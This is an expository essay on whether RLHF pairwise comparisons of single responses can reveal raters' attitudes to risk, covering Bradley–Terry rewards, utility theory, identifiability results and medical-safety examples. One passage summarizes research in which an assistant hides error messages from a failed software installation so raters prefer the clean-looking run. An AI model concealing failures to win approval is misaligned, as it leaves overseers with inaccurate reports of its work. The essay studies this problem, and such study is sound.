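# Can pairwise comparisons of single outcomes reveal human attitudes toward risk?

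## What raters compare and what a trained model does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of what the models write. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Someone who could not write an ideal reply to a question about chest pain can often still tell which of two replies is better, and RLHF turns many such choices into a training signal.

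Raters choose between finished texts, but a trained model draws its reply to each question at random from a range of possible replies, so the same question may get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Preferring one model to another therefore means preferring one spread of possible replies to another. That preference depends partly on a person's attitude to risk, which is how they rank gambles, beyond how they rank the outcomes those gambles can yield. Researchers disagree about whether choices between finished texts reveal anything about that attitude.

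### From comparisons to a trained model

The data come from raters, who are people or sometimes other models. A rater receives a prompt (a question or request) and gives feedback on some responses to it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) reports that some developers ask for a ranking of several responses, some also ask for scores from 1 to 5, and others ask for a choice between two. Developers often convert even rankings and scores into pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, which discards the size of the gap between the two.

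Next, developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives every response a number, its reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, set out the usual formula, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater chooses A is

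P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The log-odds of choosing A over B equal A's reward minus B's. The rater therefore chooses A 50% of the time when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. The fitting procedure searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding 100 to every reward would leave every probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the rewards.

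The last step changes the language model itself. A training algorithm adjusts it to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward of its responses − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and τ sets its weight. Developers add the penalty because the reward model has errors, which an unrestrained algorithm would exploit. In the best solution, the probability of each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/τ), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The trained model's behavior therefore depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as on their order. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues derive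 it from the same objective and Bradley–Terry formula, so the gaps between rewards matter there too.

### One reply against a range of replies

Training shapes a policy, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines as a rule that assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Decision theorists would call such a distribution a lottery, meaning a set of outcomes with a stated probability for each. Raters compare finished responses, which are single outcomes with no chance left in them, while training selects among lotteries by their average reward.

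Repeated testing on medical cases shows how much a single reply leaves out. For *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers had each model answer 60 clinical cases ten times and calculated the expected score of the worst answer in a batch. That score fell by two thirds for the 2025 models Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B as the batch grew to ten. It fell by about a third for MedGPT, a specialist model and the steadiest system tested.

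### Two policies for one medical question

Suppose raters compare three responses to a medical question. G is excellent, M is cautious and leaves part of the question open, and H could harm a patient who followed it. Every rater prefers G to M and M to H. A model could follow policy S, which always gives M, or policy R, which gives G 95% of the time and H the other 5%.

A failure rate of 5% is realistic. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians judged how the late-2024 versions of four public chatbots answered 222 patient-style questions. They found 5% of replies unsafe for the best chatbot and 13% for the worst two. Each chatbot answered each question only once, so these figures don't separate chance variation in the replies from differences between questions. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*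 (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on 1,100 deliberately risky medical prompts. Among the closed models, unsafe reply rates ranged from 0.2% for GPT-5.3 to 8.7% for Grok-4.3.

If a developer could train a policy to give G every time, the ranking alone would be enough to choose that policy, and nobody would need to weigh S against R. That choice arises because a model's abilities, and the penalty that ties it to its starting point, put some policies out of reach. For example, a model that goes into detail will get some of the details wrong. The ranking is enough to decide easy cases, such as a policy that gives G half the time and M half the time, which is clearly better than S, but it isn't enough to decide between S and R.

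A utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is to a person. With ordinal utility, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so 3, 2, 1 and 1000, 2, 1 describe the same ranking of outcomes G, M and H. With cardinal utility, ratios of differences also have meaning, so one can ask whether the step from H up to M is nine or forty-nine times the step from M up to G. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

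The expected utility of a policy is the average of the utilities of its responses, each weighted by its probability. Here are two sets of utilities that fit the raters' ranking:

| Utilities of G, M, H | Expected utility of S | Expected utility of R | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0.90, 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | R |
| 1, 0.98, 0 | 0.98 | 0.95 | S |

The verdict flips where the utility of M passes 0.95, but any value between 0 and 1 fits the three pairwise comparisons (G over M, M over H, G over H). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that comparing averages of ordinal utilities makes no sense, since a permissible change of the numbers can reverse the result.

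### How gambles give utility a scale

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring cardinal utility by asking people about gambles. A person chooses between M for certain and a gamble that yields G with probability p and H otherwise. The experimenter raises p from zero until the person is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.90, M has a utility of 0.90 on a scale where H is 0 and G is 1.

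This procedure presupposes that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when that holds. Their theorem rests on four axioms about a person's preferences between lotteries, given here as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022):

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person finds at least one as good as the other.
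- Transitivity: if the first lottery is at least as good as the second, and the second at least as good as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Continuity: if three lotteries stand in that order, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers.

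A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when the person ranks all lotteries by the expected value of a single utility function on outcomes. This function, called the person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The axioms imply that a lottery's value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. By continuity, each outcome is as good as some gamble between the best outcome, G, and the worst, H. By independence, we can replace the outcome with that gamble in any lottery. Once every outcome is replaced, each lottery is a gamble between G and H, and the better lottery is the one with the greater chance of G. For example, if M has a value of 0.90, it is as good as a 90% chance of G and a 10% chance of H, so a policy that gives M half the time and H half the time is as good as a 45% chance of G.

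Continuity may look doubtful when H could kill someone, because many people feel that no probability of winning $10 could make up for any chance of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory counters that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the small risk of being killed. Independence is more doubtful, since many people's choices violate it.

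Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the theorem in theory gives a designer "license to construct such functions", meaning reward functions, but that its assumptions fit human raters badly. A simpler problem is that the theorem takes preferences between lotteries as input, while raters in RLHF report preferences between realized responses. A realized response can be treated as a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1, but preferences among such lotteries only rank the outcomes, and a ranking yields only ordinal utility.

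### Attitude to risk, and what data can fix

For a person who obeys the axioms, the utility of M determines their attitude to risk over these three answers. If that utility is 0.90, the person chooses the gamble R, and if it is 0.98, they choose S. Economists often express such attitudes through a certainty equivalent, the sure outcome that a person finds as good as a given lottery. If the utility of M is 0.95, M is the certainty equivalent of R.

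An even chance of $100 or nothing pays $50 on average, and someone who would swap it for a sure $40 counts as risk-averse. Medical answers have no such units, so there is no "average answer" to compare R with. Even with money, attitude to risk is hard to separate from marginal utility, the worth of one more unit of the good. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a study of how language models choose between gambles, cautions that it cannot fully separate the two. A person may turn down the gamble because a second $50 would be worth less to them than the first, even if they don't dislike chance itself. A separate, disputed question is whether the 0.90 for M also measures how much better M is than H when no gamble is involved.

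A kind of data *identifies* a quantity if an unlimited amount of that data would fix the quantity's value. More comparisons will correct ordinary statistical error, such as a wrong ranking of G, M and H based on only ten comparisons. But if raters always choose the better response, even a billion comparisons leave the utility of M anywhere between 0 and 1. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a general version of this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. The Bradley–Terry formula does produce differences in reward, but only by assuming that how often raters choose one response over another reflects the size of the difference.

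These problems arise even with a single rater. Disagreement among raters adds another. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives the example of a population in which 70% of users mildly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. The standard fit favors the majority's option however strongly the minority feels. In the case of G, M and H, the better policy is undetermined even though everyone agrees on the ranking.

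The answer affects, among other things, how much everyday helpfulness a developer should give up to avoid a rare disaster. Raters will seldom see such disasters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that when 10,000 replies were sampled for each of 313 harmful requests, 6 to 60 times as many requests drew at least one harmful reply as when only one reply was sampled for each. Trade-offs between prompts pose the same problem, because a developer does not know which prompt will come next, so a policy is also a lottery over prompts. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling error with removing dangerous medical advice. Raters would choose the corrected text nearly every time in both cases, so the comparisons give the two fixes equal weight. Training still makes trade-offs between prompts. In a DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked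 on 100 held-out examples, the overall loss (the error that training reduces) fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they had at the start. Serious errors can also be concentrated in a few prompts and hidden by an average score. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that one clinical question drew wrong answers from all 34 models and high-risk errors from 33 of them.

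## The case that comparisons cannot show attitudes to risk

Suppose that raters compare every pair of responses to a prompt, always choose the better one, and all agree. Their choices give a complete and correct ranking of the responses, which is better data than any developer will ever have. The case against comparisons is that even this ranking does not determine the raters' attitude to risk, so more or cleaner data would not help.

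Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz raised the problem early, in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023). They call an agent risk-aligned if it acts according to its user's attitude to risk, and they warn that preference data may contain no information about risk because of how the queries are set up. They also ran experiments with a well-known 2017 RLHF agent in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares, but their abstract doesn't give the results. The argument can be made with a few lines of algebra, so it doesn't depend on experiments.

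### What a perfect ranking settles

Number the responses from worst to best, 1 to n, and write u₁ < u₂ < … < uₙ for their utilities. For a policy P, let p(k) be the chance that it gives response k or something better, which statisticians call a tail probability. Every reply is worth at least u₁. With probability p(2) it is worth at least the step from u₁ to u₂ on top of that, with probability p(3) the next step as well, and so on:

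expected utility of P = u₁ + (u₂ − u₁) × p(2) + (u₃ − u₂) × p(3) + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁) × p(n)

Subtracting the same expression for another policy Q, with tail probabilities q(k), gives

difference = (u₂ − u₁) × (p(2) − q(2)) + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁) × (p(n) − q(n))

Each term is a utility step times a difference in tail probability. A developer can estimate the tail probabilities by sampling from the two policies. The ranking adds only that every utility step is positive.

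If no difference in tail probability is negative and at least one is positive, P has the higher expected utility for everyone who shares the ranking, whatever the size of their steps. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. If one difference is positive and another is negative, the ranking doesn't determine whether a person prefers P or Q. They prefer P if their step is large enough where the difference is positive, and Q if their step is large enough where it is negative.

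In the medical example, the two steps run from the harmful answer H up to the cautious M, and from M up to the excellent G. These are the tail probabilities for the gamble R and the safe policy S:

| Level | Chance under R | Chance under S | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M or better | 0.95 | 1 | −0.05 |
| G | 0.95 | 0 | +0.95 |

Neither policy dominates. R is better if 0.95 times the step from M to G exceeds 0.05 times the step from H to M, that is, if the step from H to M is less than 19 times the step from M to G. The ranking does not determine the ratio of these two steps.

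Adding more responses to the list doesn't show how large the gaps between them are, because the number of responses in a gap depends on which ones were generated. If raters can put 500 different responses in order between H and M, and only ten between M and G, it doesn't follow that the lower gap is bigger. A developer could reverse the counts by sampling a thousand variants that are each slightly better than M, without changing anyone's attitude to risk.

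### Rewards that add up over time

Most of the formal results come from research on agents that act in steps, such as game players and robots. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) below 1 for each step of delay.

The closest published match to R and S is a counterexample in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky action that wins half the time and loses 10 otherwise. Noiseless raters prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action is worth −0.5 on average if the win is worth 9 and +0.5 if it is worth 11, so the best action changes while the preference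 data stay the same.

Knox and colleagues propose that raters may judge decisions rather than results, comparing what the agent did with the best thing it could have done. If the win is worth 11, such a rater prefers the risky action to the safe one even when the gamble has just lost. These judgments would reveal an attitude to risk, but only because the rater knows the odds and evaluates the gamble itself. Someone who reads one chatbot reply doesn't know what else the model might have written or how likely each alternative was.

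Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. In some environments, noiseless comparisons between stretches of behavior determine everything about the rewards except their unit and the rewards for events that can't happen. In others, any change to the rewards fits the data as long as it preserves their order and keeps zero at zero. If raters compare lotteries over trajectories instead, their choices determine the return of every possible trajectory in any environment, except for the choice of zero and unit. Reward can still be moved from one step to another without contradicting those choices, but this never affects which policy is better.

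Finding the best policy in a world with chance requires averaging the values of outcomes, and changing those values can reverse which average is higher even if their order stays the same. Skalse and colleagues found that most of the data sources they studied, including demonstrations and numerical scores, are in principle enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but noiseless comparisons are not. In their analysis, noisy comparisons can provide more information, but only under an assumption about error rates like Bradley–Terry's.

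The claim that noiseless comparisons yield only an order has an exception. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with one state and two actions, where the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice also gives a total of 1 + γ, because the second reward comes one step later and is discounted by γ. A rater is therefore indifferent between taking the first action twice and taking the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards without any gamble. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally that if γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns differ only in zero point and unit.

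The exception doesn't apply to ordinary chatbot training. When a model writes a reply, each word produces a longer text that can be reached in only one way, so the possible replies form a branching tree. Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped environment the returns can be transformed in any way, because a reward function can assign a separate number to each endpoint. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language-model applications treat a comparison as covering a single step, so there are no rewards to add up.

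Even where rewards add up, the comparisons don't reveal a person's attitude to risk, so the method has to assume one. Skalse and Abate mention someone who would rather have a policy that reliably earns 5 than one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, although the gamble averages 5.5. If this person ranks sure outcomes by their total reward, they give the same answers as someone who cares only about the average. A learning algorithm that assumes additive rewards would recover the totals correctly but then choose the gamble. By the same theorem, no additive reward function could express this person's caution, because the return can be transformed only by changing its zero and unit. The comparisons give a cardinal measure of the totals, but a person's utility for risky choices may be a curved function of those totals.

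### Weights between prompts

Chatbots answer many different prompts, and this opens a second gap. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only comparisons of responses can pick the most preferred available model for every possible preference and every set of available models. The theorem covers RLHF, DPO and any future method that uses the same data. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that some algorithm always succeeds. Offer it two models, A and B, that differ on only two prompts. A does better on a medical question, and B does better on a request to polish a letter.
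2. Imagine two people who agree about the responses to each prompt. One of them cares more about the medical question and prefers A overall, while the other cares more about the letter and prefers B.
3. The two people would make identical comparisons. The algorithm therefore receives the same data in both cases and returns the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

The two people in this proof have the same attitude to risk within each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum define prompt-level preferences to include preferences over lotteries over responses, and they assume that the two people share all of them. The proof would therefore still work if raters answered questions about gambles, as long as each gamble stayed within one prompt. The algorithm lacks information about how much a gain on one prompt is worth relative to a gain on another.

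The mathematics behind the theorem makes the difference precise. Whitfill and Slocum show that a person who obeys the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when comparing models ranks them by

sum over all prompts x and responses y of (probability of y given x) × r(x, y)

The numbers r(x, y) may have a different zero for each prompt, but they must all share one unit. Gambles within a prompt can determine that prompt's utilities only up to its own zero and unit. With 1,000 prompts, 999 ratios between units are still unknown. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters what they would pay for each improvement, which is meant to supply a common unit.

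The same proof works for risk if the two models are S and R and the two people place the utility of M at different points between those of H and G. S and R need to differ on only one prompt. Comparisons of single responses therefore don't determine the spacing of utilities within a prompt or the weights between prompts, and knowing one of these wouldn't determine the other.

An impossibility theorem of this kind shows only that no algorithm is right every time. There could still be one that is usually right, or one whose mistakes do very little harm.

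### How much a ranking can cost

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, quantify the loss. They treat a language model as having a fixed stock of strategies from its initial training on text. Later training only adjusts which strategy it uses on which query. A model can't distinguish all queries, so it must use the same strategy on many of them. Choosing that strategy resembles an election in which the queries are voters and the strategies are candidates.

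One of their examples has three strategies and three queries that the model can't distinguish. With numbers filled in, it looks like this:

| Strategy | Utility on query 1 | Utility on query 2 | Utility on query 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

C is the best strategy overall, although it doesn't come first on any query. Standard RLHF here in effect counts how many rivals each strategy beats on each query. A gets four points, C three and B two, so RLHF selects A. A better way of counting wouldn't solve the problem, because the rankings would be the same if C were worth only 0.1 on each query, and then A would be the best strategy.

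Zhao and colleagues argue that careful reasoning is often in C's position. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they selected two correct answers, one in which the model backtracked (stopped to reconsider its work) and one in which it didn't. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Backtracking makes the answer slightly longer on most questions and helps a lot on the few where the first attempt goes wrong. Since both answers in each pair were correct, the rater saw the added length but not the benefit. The experiment therefore shows how comparisons can penalize a cautious strategy, but it doesn't measure whether the benefit of caution outweighs the added length.

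Their main theorem concerns the worst case. For any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is a set of utilities under which the best reachable model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even if the algorithm can request unlimited, noiseless comparisons as it goes, provided there are many more queries than strategies.

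A simplified case shows where the square root comes from. Take 100 strategies and a model that can't distinguish between its queries. The queries fall into ten equal groups, with a different strategy ranked first in each, and the rankings give no reason to favor any of these ten. The algorithm may choose at random, but at least one of the ten has a 10% or lower probability of being chosen. Suppose that this strategy is worth 1 on the queries where it ranks first, that every other strategy is worth almost nothing on those queries, and that all 100 are worth about 0.01 on the rest. Its average utility is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, while every other strategy averages about 0.009. The algorithm's expected utility is at most 0.1 × 0.109 + 0.9 × 0.009 = 0.019, so the best strategy's average utility is almost six times as high. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation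 gives a factor of about 51.

The loss in this case comes from not knowing whether a query's first choice is far ahead of the rest or barely ahead. The same kind of ignorance prevents a choice between R and S. Differences in the total utility at stake can't explain the loss, because the utilities of the 100 strategies add up to 1 on every query. The theorem proves that bad cases exist, not that real training loses this much, and nobody knows how to count the strategies in an actual language model.

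The same literature suggests a remedy, which is to ask voters for a few numbers as well as a ranking. Zhao and colleagues cite *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019), which studies voting rules that do this. It shows that with m candidates, asking each voter a number of questions proportional to (log m)² is enough to keep the loss below a fixed factor, however large m becomes. In the analogy, voters correspond to queries to the chatbot and candidates to strategies, so the total number of questions still grows with the number of queries. The square of the base-2 logarithm is about 44 for 100 strategies and 177 for 10,000. The theorem does not specify the constant of proportionality, so this method is only certain to need fewer questions than scoring every strategy when there are very many strategies.

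A single number per voter isn't enough in general. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), a survey of this field, reports that it leaves a loss that can grow in proportion to the number of candidates, at least for rules that don't randomize. The medical example is small enough to need only one number, the place of M between H and G. But that number has to reflect what people would accept in a gamble, and a score out of ten may measure something else.

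### When dominance is enough

A developer could accept all this and reply that most improvements can be judged without knowing people's attitudes to risk. If a new version turns some harmful answers into cautious ones and some cautious answers into excellent ones, and makes nothing worse, it dominates the old version. Aouad and colleagues prove a related result. If training doesn't penalize moving away from the starting model, and models give one fixed response to each prompt, then any two utility functions that rank outcomes in the same order lead to the same trained models.

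The reply is partly right even for standard RLHF, which has a penalty. Training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/τ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the rewards rank the responses to a prompt correctly, better responses get larger multipliers, so responses below some point in the ranking lose probability and those above it gain. The chance of a response at least as good as any given level therefore never falls. This means that the trained policy dominates the starting one on that prompt, even if the gaps between rewards are wrong.

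The problem arises when choosing between trained policies. Suppose the starting model produces H 10% of the time, M 60% and G 30%. Two reward models both rank G above M above H, but one yields H, M and G multipliers of 1, 10 and 12, and the other yields 1, 2 and 12.

| Policy | H | M | G | Expected utility if M is worth 0.90 | Expected utility if M is worth 0.98 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
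| Starting model | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.840 | 0.888 |
| Multipliers 1, 10, 12 | 1.0% | 61.9% | 37.1% | 0.928 | 0.977 |
| Multipliers 1, 2, 12 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 73.5% | 0.955 | 0.975 |

Both trained policies dominate the starting model, and neither dominates the other. The policy in the last row gives twice as many harmful answers and twice as many excellent ones as the other trained policy. It is better if the step from H to M is less than 36 times the step from M to G. A developer with a perfect ranking would know that either kind of training is an improvement, but not which one to use.

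Dominance can settle such a choice more often when people rank the responses less finely. With two levels, such as safe and unsafe, it always can, because there is only one step between them. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking raters to call a tie unless one response is much better, which would make the ranking coarser. But grading answers only as safe or unsafe treats G and M as equally good, so it favors S over R by ignoring all of R's advantage.

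With more levels, dominance quickly becomes rare between unrelated policies. If two policies' probabilities for n levels are independent random draws that favor no level over another, the chance that one policy dominates the other is 2/n, which is 67% for three levels, 20% for ten and 2% for a hundred. This is because the differences in probability add up to zero across the levels. If they are arranged in a circle, exactly one of the n equally likely starting points makes every running total before the last positive, and exactly one makes them all negative. Dominance is probably more common in practice, because successive versions of one model are not random draws and developers try to make each version better.

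Unless a new version of a model is at least as good as the old one on every prompt, calling it better overall requires deciding how much weight each prompt gets. The DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked gives little reason to expect a new version to meet that standard, although a higher loss on some prompts doesn't prove that the replies got worse.

Dominance is also hard to confirm at the bottom of the ranking, where errors matter most. If a model gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 replies, a test of 1,000 replies will include no such answer about 90% of the time. Two versions could therefore look equally safe in such a test even if one is less safe than the other.

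Dominance is least useful for deciding how cautious a model should be. Training a model to hedge or refuse more often usually removes some harmful answers and some excellent ones. This raises the chance of getting an answer at least as good as a cautious one but lowers the chance of getting an excellent one, so dominance doesn't determine whether the change is an improvement.

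## The case that inconsistent choices supply the missing information

Real raters, unlike the ones imagined so far, sometimes choose the worse response, and the same person may answer the same question differently a week later. Some researchers see this inconsistency as useful. If people choose the worse response more often when two responses are close in value, the frequency of such choices shows how close the values are. A developer could then work out where the utility of M lies between those of H and G without asking anyone about gambles.

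Psychologists have good evidence for the premise that people choose more consistently when the options differ more. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, review experiments in which people pick the brighter of two lights or the louder of two sounds more reliably as the difference grows. The pattern also holds for matters of taste, such as favorite colors. In a 1951 experiment on bets, Mosteller and Nogee found that people chose the option with the higher estimated utility more often when the gap in utility was wider.

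### Turning frequencies into rewards

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a developer can work backwards from the probability P that raters choose A over B:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose raters choose G over M 80% of the time and M over H 95% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1 and 19 to 1, so the gaps in reward are ln 4 = 1.39 and ln 19 = 2.94. With H at 0, M is at 2.94 and G at 4.33. On a scale from 0 to 1, M is at 0.68, so the gamble R is better than the safe policy S. The model also predicts that the odds multiply, so raters should choose G over H at odds of 76 to 1, or 98.7% of the time, which the developer can check.

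Skalse and colleagues prove how much such frequencies reveal about agents that act in steps, assuming that raters follow this formula with a known amount of noise. If raters compare every possible stretch of behavior, including single steps and an empty stretch with zero reward, their choice frequencies determine the reward for every step that can occur, including its zero and unit. If raters compare only whole trajectories from the start, the frequencies determine every trajectory's total reward, except for a constant added to all of them. Noisy choices therefore reveal slightly more than choices between lotteries, which leave both the constant and the unit undetermined.

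Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, conclude that such comparisons determine the optimal policy if raters see everything that happens. They argue that the logistic curve never takes the same value twice, so each choice frequency corresponds to exactly one difference in total reward. These differences determine the total rewards up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

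Most of that paper is about raters who don't see everything. In one example, an assistant hides the error messages from a failed software installation, and raters prefer the run that looks clean. Choice frequencies then measure how much raters value what they believe happened. In the medical example, the choices of raters who don't notice that H is dangerous can't reveal how bad it is. Lang and colleagues also write that the formula doesn't describe people accurately. They use it as an optimistic assumption because they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

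Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, built a training procedure on the same idea. Raters compare a new trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory many times, and the procedure converts the average of their answers into a reward. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on these rewards with no more experience of its environment than it would need with the true rewards. This guarantee holds only if the developer knows the link function, the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice, and if this curve never becomes too flat.

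### When the link function is unknown

Wang and colleagues justify the condition about knowing the curve with an example. Raters choose the best of three outcomes over the middle one 70% of the time, the middle over the worst 80% of the time, and the best over the worst 90.3% of the time. The logistic curve fits these frequencies. So does a curve made of two straight lines, on which the probability starts at 50%, rises by one percentage point for every 0.01 of reward until the difference reaches 0.3, and then rises about half as fast. The two curves imply different rewards. Now offer a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst, against the middle outcome for certain:

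| Link function | Rewards of best, middle, worst | Average reward of the gamble | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | 0.847, 0, −1.386 | −0.024 | Middle outcome |
| Two straight lines | 0.2, 0, −0.3 | +0.005 | Gamble |

Wang and colleagues appear to have swapped the two probabilities in print. With the probabilities in their proof, a 39% chance of the best outcome and a 61% chance of the worst, the gamble is worse under both curves, so there is no reversal.

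The two curves in this example differ only slightly. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the logistic curve gives the middle outcome a value of 0.62 and the other curve gives it 0.60. But to fit the observed frequencies, a rising curve only has to give 70% for one difference, 80% for a larger one and 90.3% for their sum. The larger difference could be 1.1 times the smaller one or a hundred times as big. Without a known link function, the middle outcome could therefore lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. That range is narrower than a ranking alone would give, but it wouldn't settle the choice between R and S.

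Kallus (2025) proves in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that if the set of responses is rich enough, choice frequencies determine the rewards even when nobody knows the link function. Only a zero for each prompt and one common unit remain undetermined. This works because equal choice frequencies imply equal differences in reward. Suppose raters choose G over M 80% of the time. The developer looks for a response that loses to M 80% of the time, then for another that loses to that one 80% of the time, and so on down to H. If it takes 19 such steps to get from M to H, the difference in reward between H and M is 19 times the difference between M and G, whatever the link function.

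Kallus's theorem still requires choice frequencies to depend on *differences* in reward. Zhao and colleagues consider a formula without that property, which they call a Bradley–Terry model with linear scores:

P(A over B) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

Here u is a positive utility, and only ratios of utilities matter. Setting u equal to exp(r) gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. The two formulas therefore fit exactly the same data, and a developer could not determine which to use by collecting more comparisons or responses. Yet they imply different choices about gambles. For the frequencies in Wang and colleagues' example, linear scores give utilities in the proportions 2.33, 1 and 0.25. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, this puts the middle outcome at 0.36 instead of 0.62. Someone offered an even chance of the best and worst outcomes in place of the middle one should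 accept if the middle outcome is at 0.36 and refuse if it is at 0.62.

The effect is even starker in the medical example. If raters choose G over M 80% of the time, linear scores make G worth four times as much as M. Since H can't be worth less than 0, M is at most 0.25 on the scale from H to G, however rarely raters choose H. A developer who used linear scores would therefore always prefer R to S.

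Other increasing functions could replace exp, each with its own formula for choice and its own ranking of gambles. So the frequencies measure utility only if the developer already knows on which scale equal differences produce equal hesitation. Whether such a scale would also govern choices between gambles is part of the dispute about strength of preference.

Under the linear scores that Zhao and colleagues consider, two responses worth 1 and 0.25 produce the same choice frequencies as two worth 0.01 and 0.0025, so raters hesitate equally over a query where a lot is at stake and one where almost nothing is. They use this to build bad cases for any pretrained model and any training algorithm. In these cases, the best reachable model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies, whereas the bound in their theorem about noiseless comparisons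 grows only with the square root of that number. The new bound is worse because the new theorem lets some queries matter far more than others, not because the comparisons are noisy. The earlier theorem held even without that freedom.

They also doubt that noise in raters' choices carries the right information about reasoning. If raters consistently prefer correct answers without backtracking, as Gemini usually did, that consistency has little to do with the value of checking across all the queries a model will get.

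### Why severe outcomes defeat the method

Suppose that the logistic curve is right and everyone knows it. At the break-even point between R and S, where M has a utility of 0.95, the step from H to M is 19 times the step from M to G. If raters choose G over M 80% of the time, the smaller step is 1.39, so the larger one is about 26. The formula then gives the following frequencies:

| Utility of M | Gap in reward between M and H | How often raters choose H over M |
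| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 12.5 | 4 times in a million |
| 0.95 | 26.3 | 4 times in a trillion |
| 0.98 | 67.9 | 3 times in 10³⁰ |

No developer can measure the last two frequencies. If raters compare M with H 1,000 times and never choose H, the true frequency is probably below 0.3%, so the gap is probably at least 5.8 and the utility of M at least 0.81. These data are compatible with every row of the table, and so with either policy.

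Careless clicks make the problem worse. Suppose the utility of M is really 0.98, so that S is better, but raters hit the wrong button once in 1,000 comparisons. The developer sees raters choose H that often, infers a gap of 6.9, and puts M at 0.83. With one slip in a million, M comes out at 0.91. In both cases the developer picks R. Such slips always make a terrible outcome look closer to an acceptable one than it is.

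This is why Wang and colleagues need a curve that never becomes too flat. The number of comparisons in their guarantee grows with the inverse square of the curve's smallest slope, and the logistic curve's slope shrinks exponentially as the gap widens. They suspect a better analysis could avoid depending on the flattest part of the curve.

The problem is milder when raters barely prefer G to M. If they choose G only 55% of the time, the smaller step is 0.20. A utility of 0.95 for M then implies that raters choose H over M about 2% of the time. A developer could measure that rate, though slips would still distort it.

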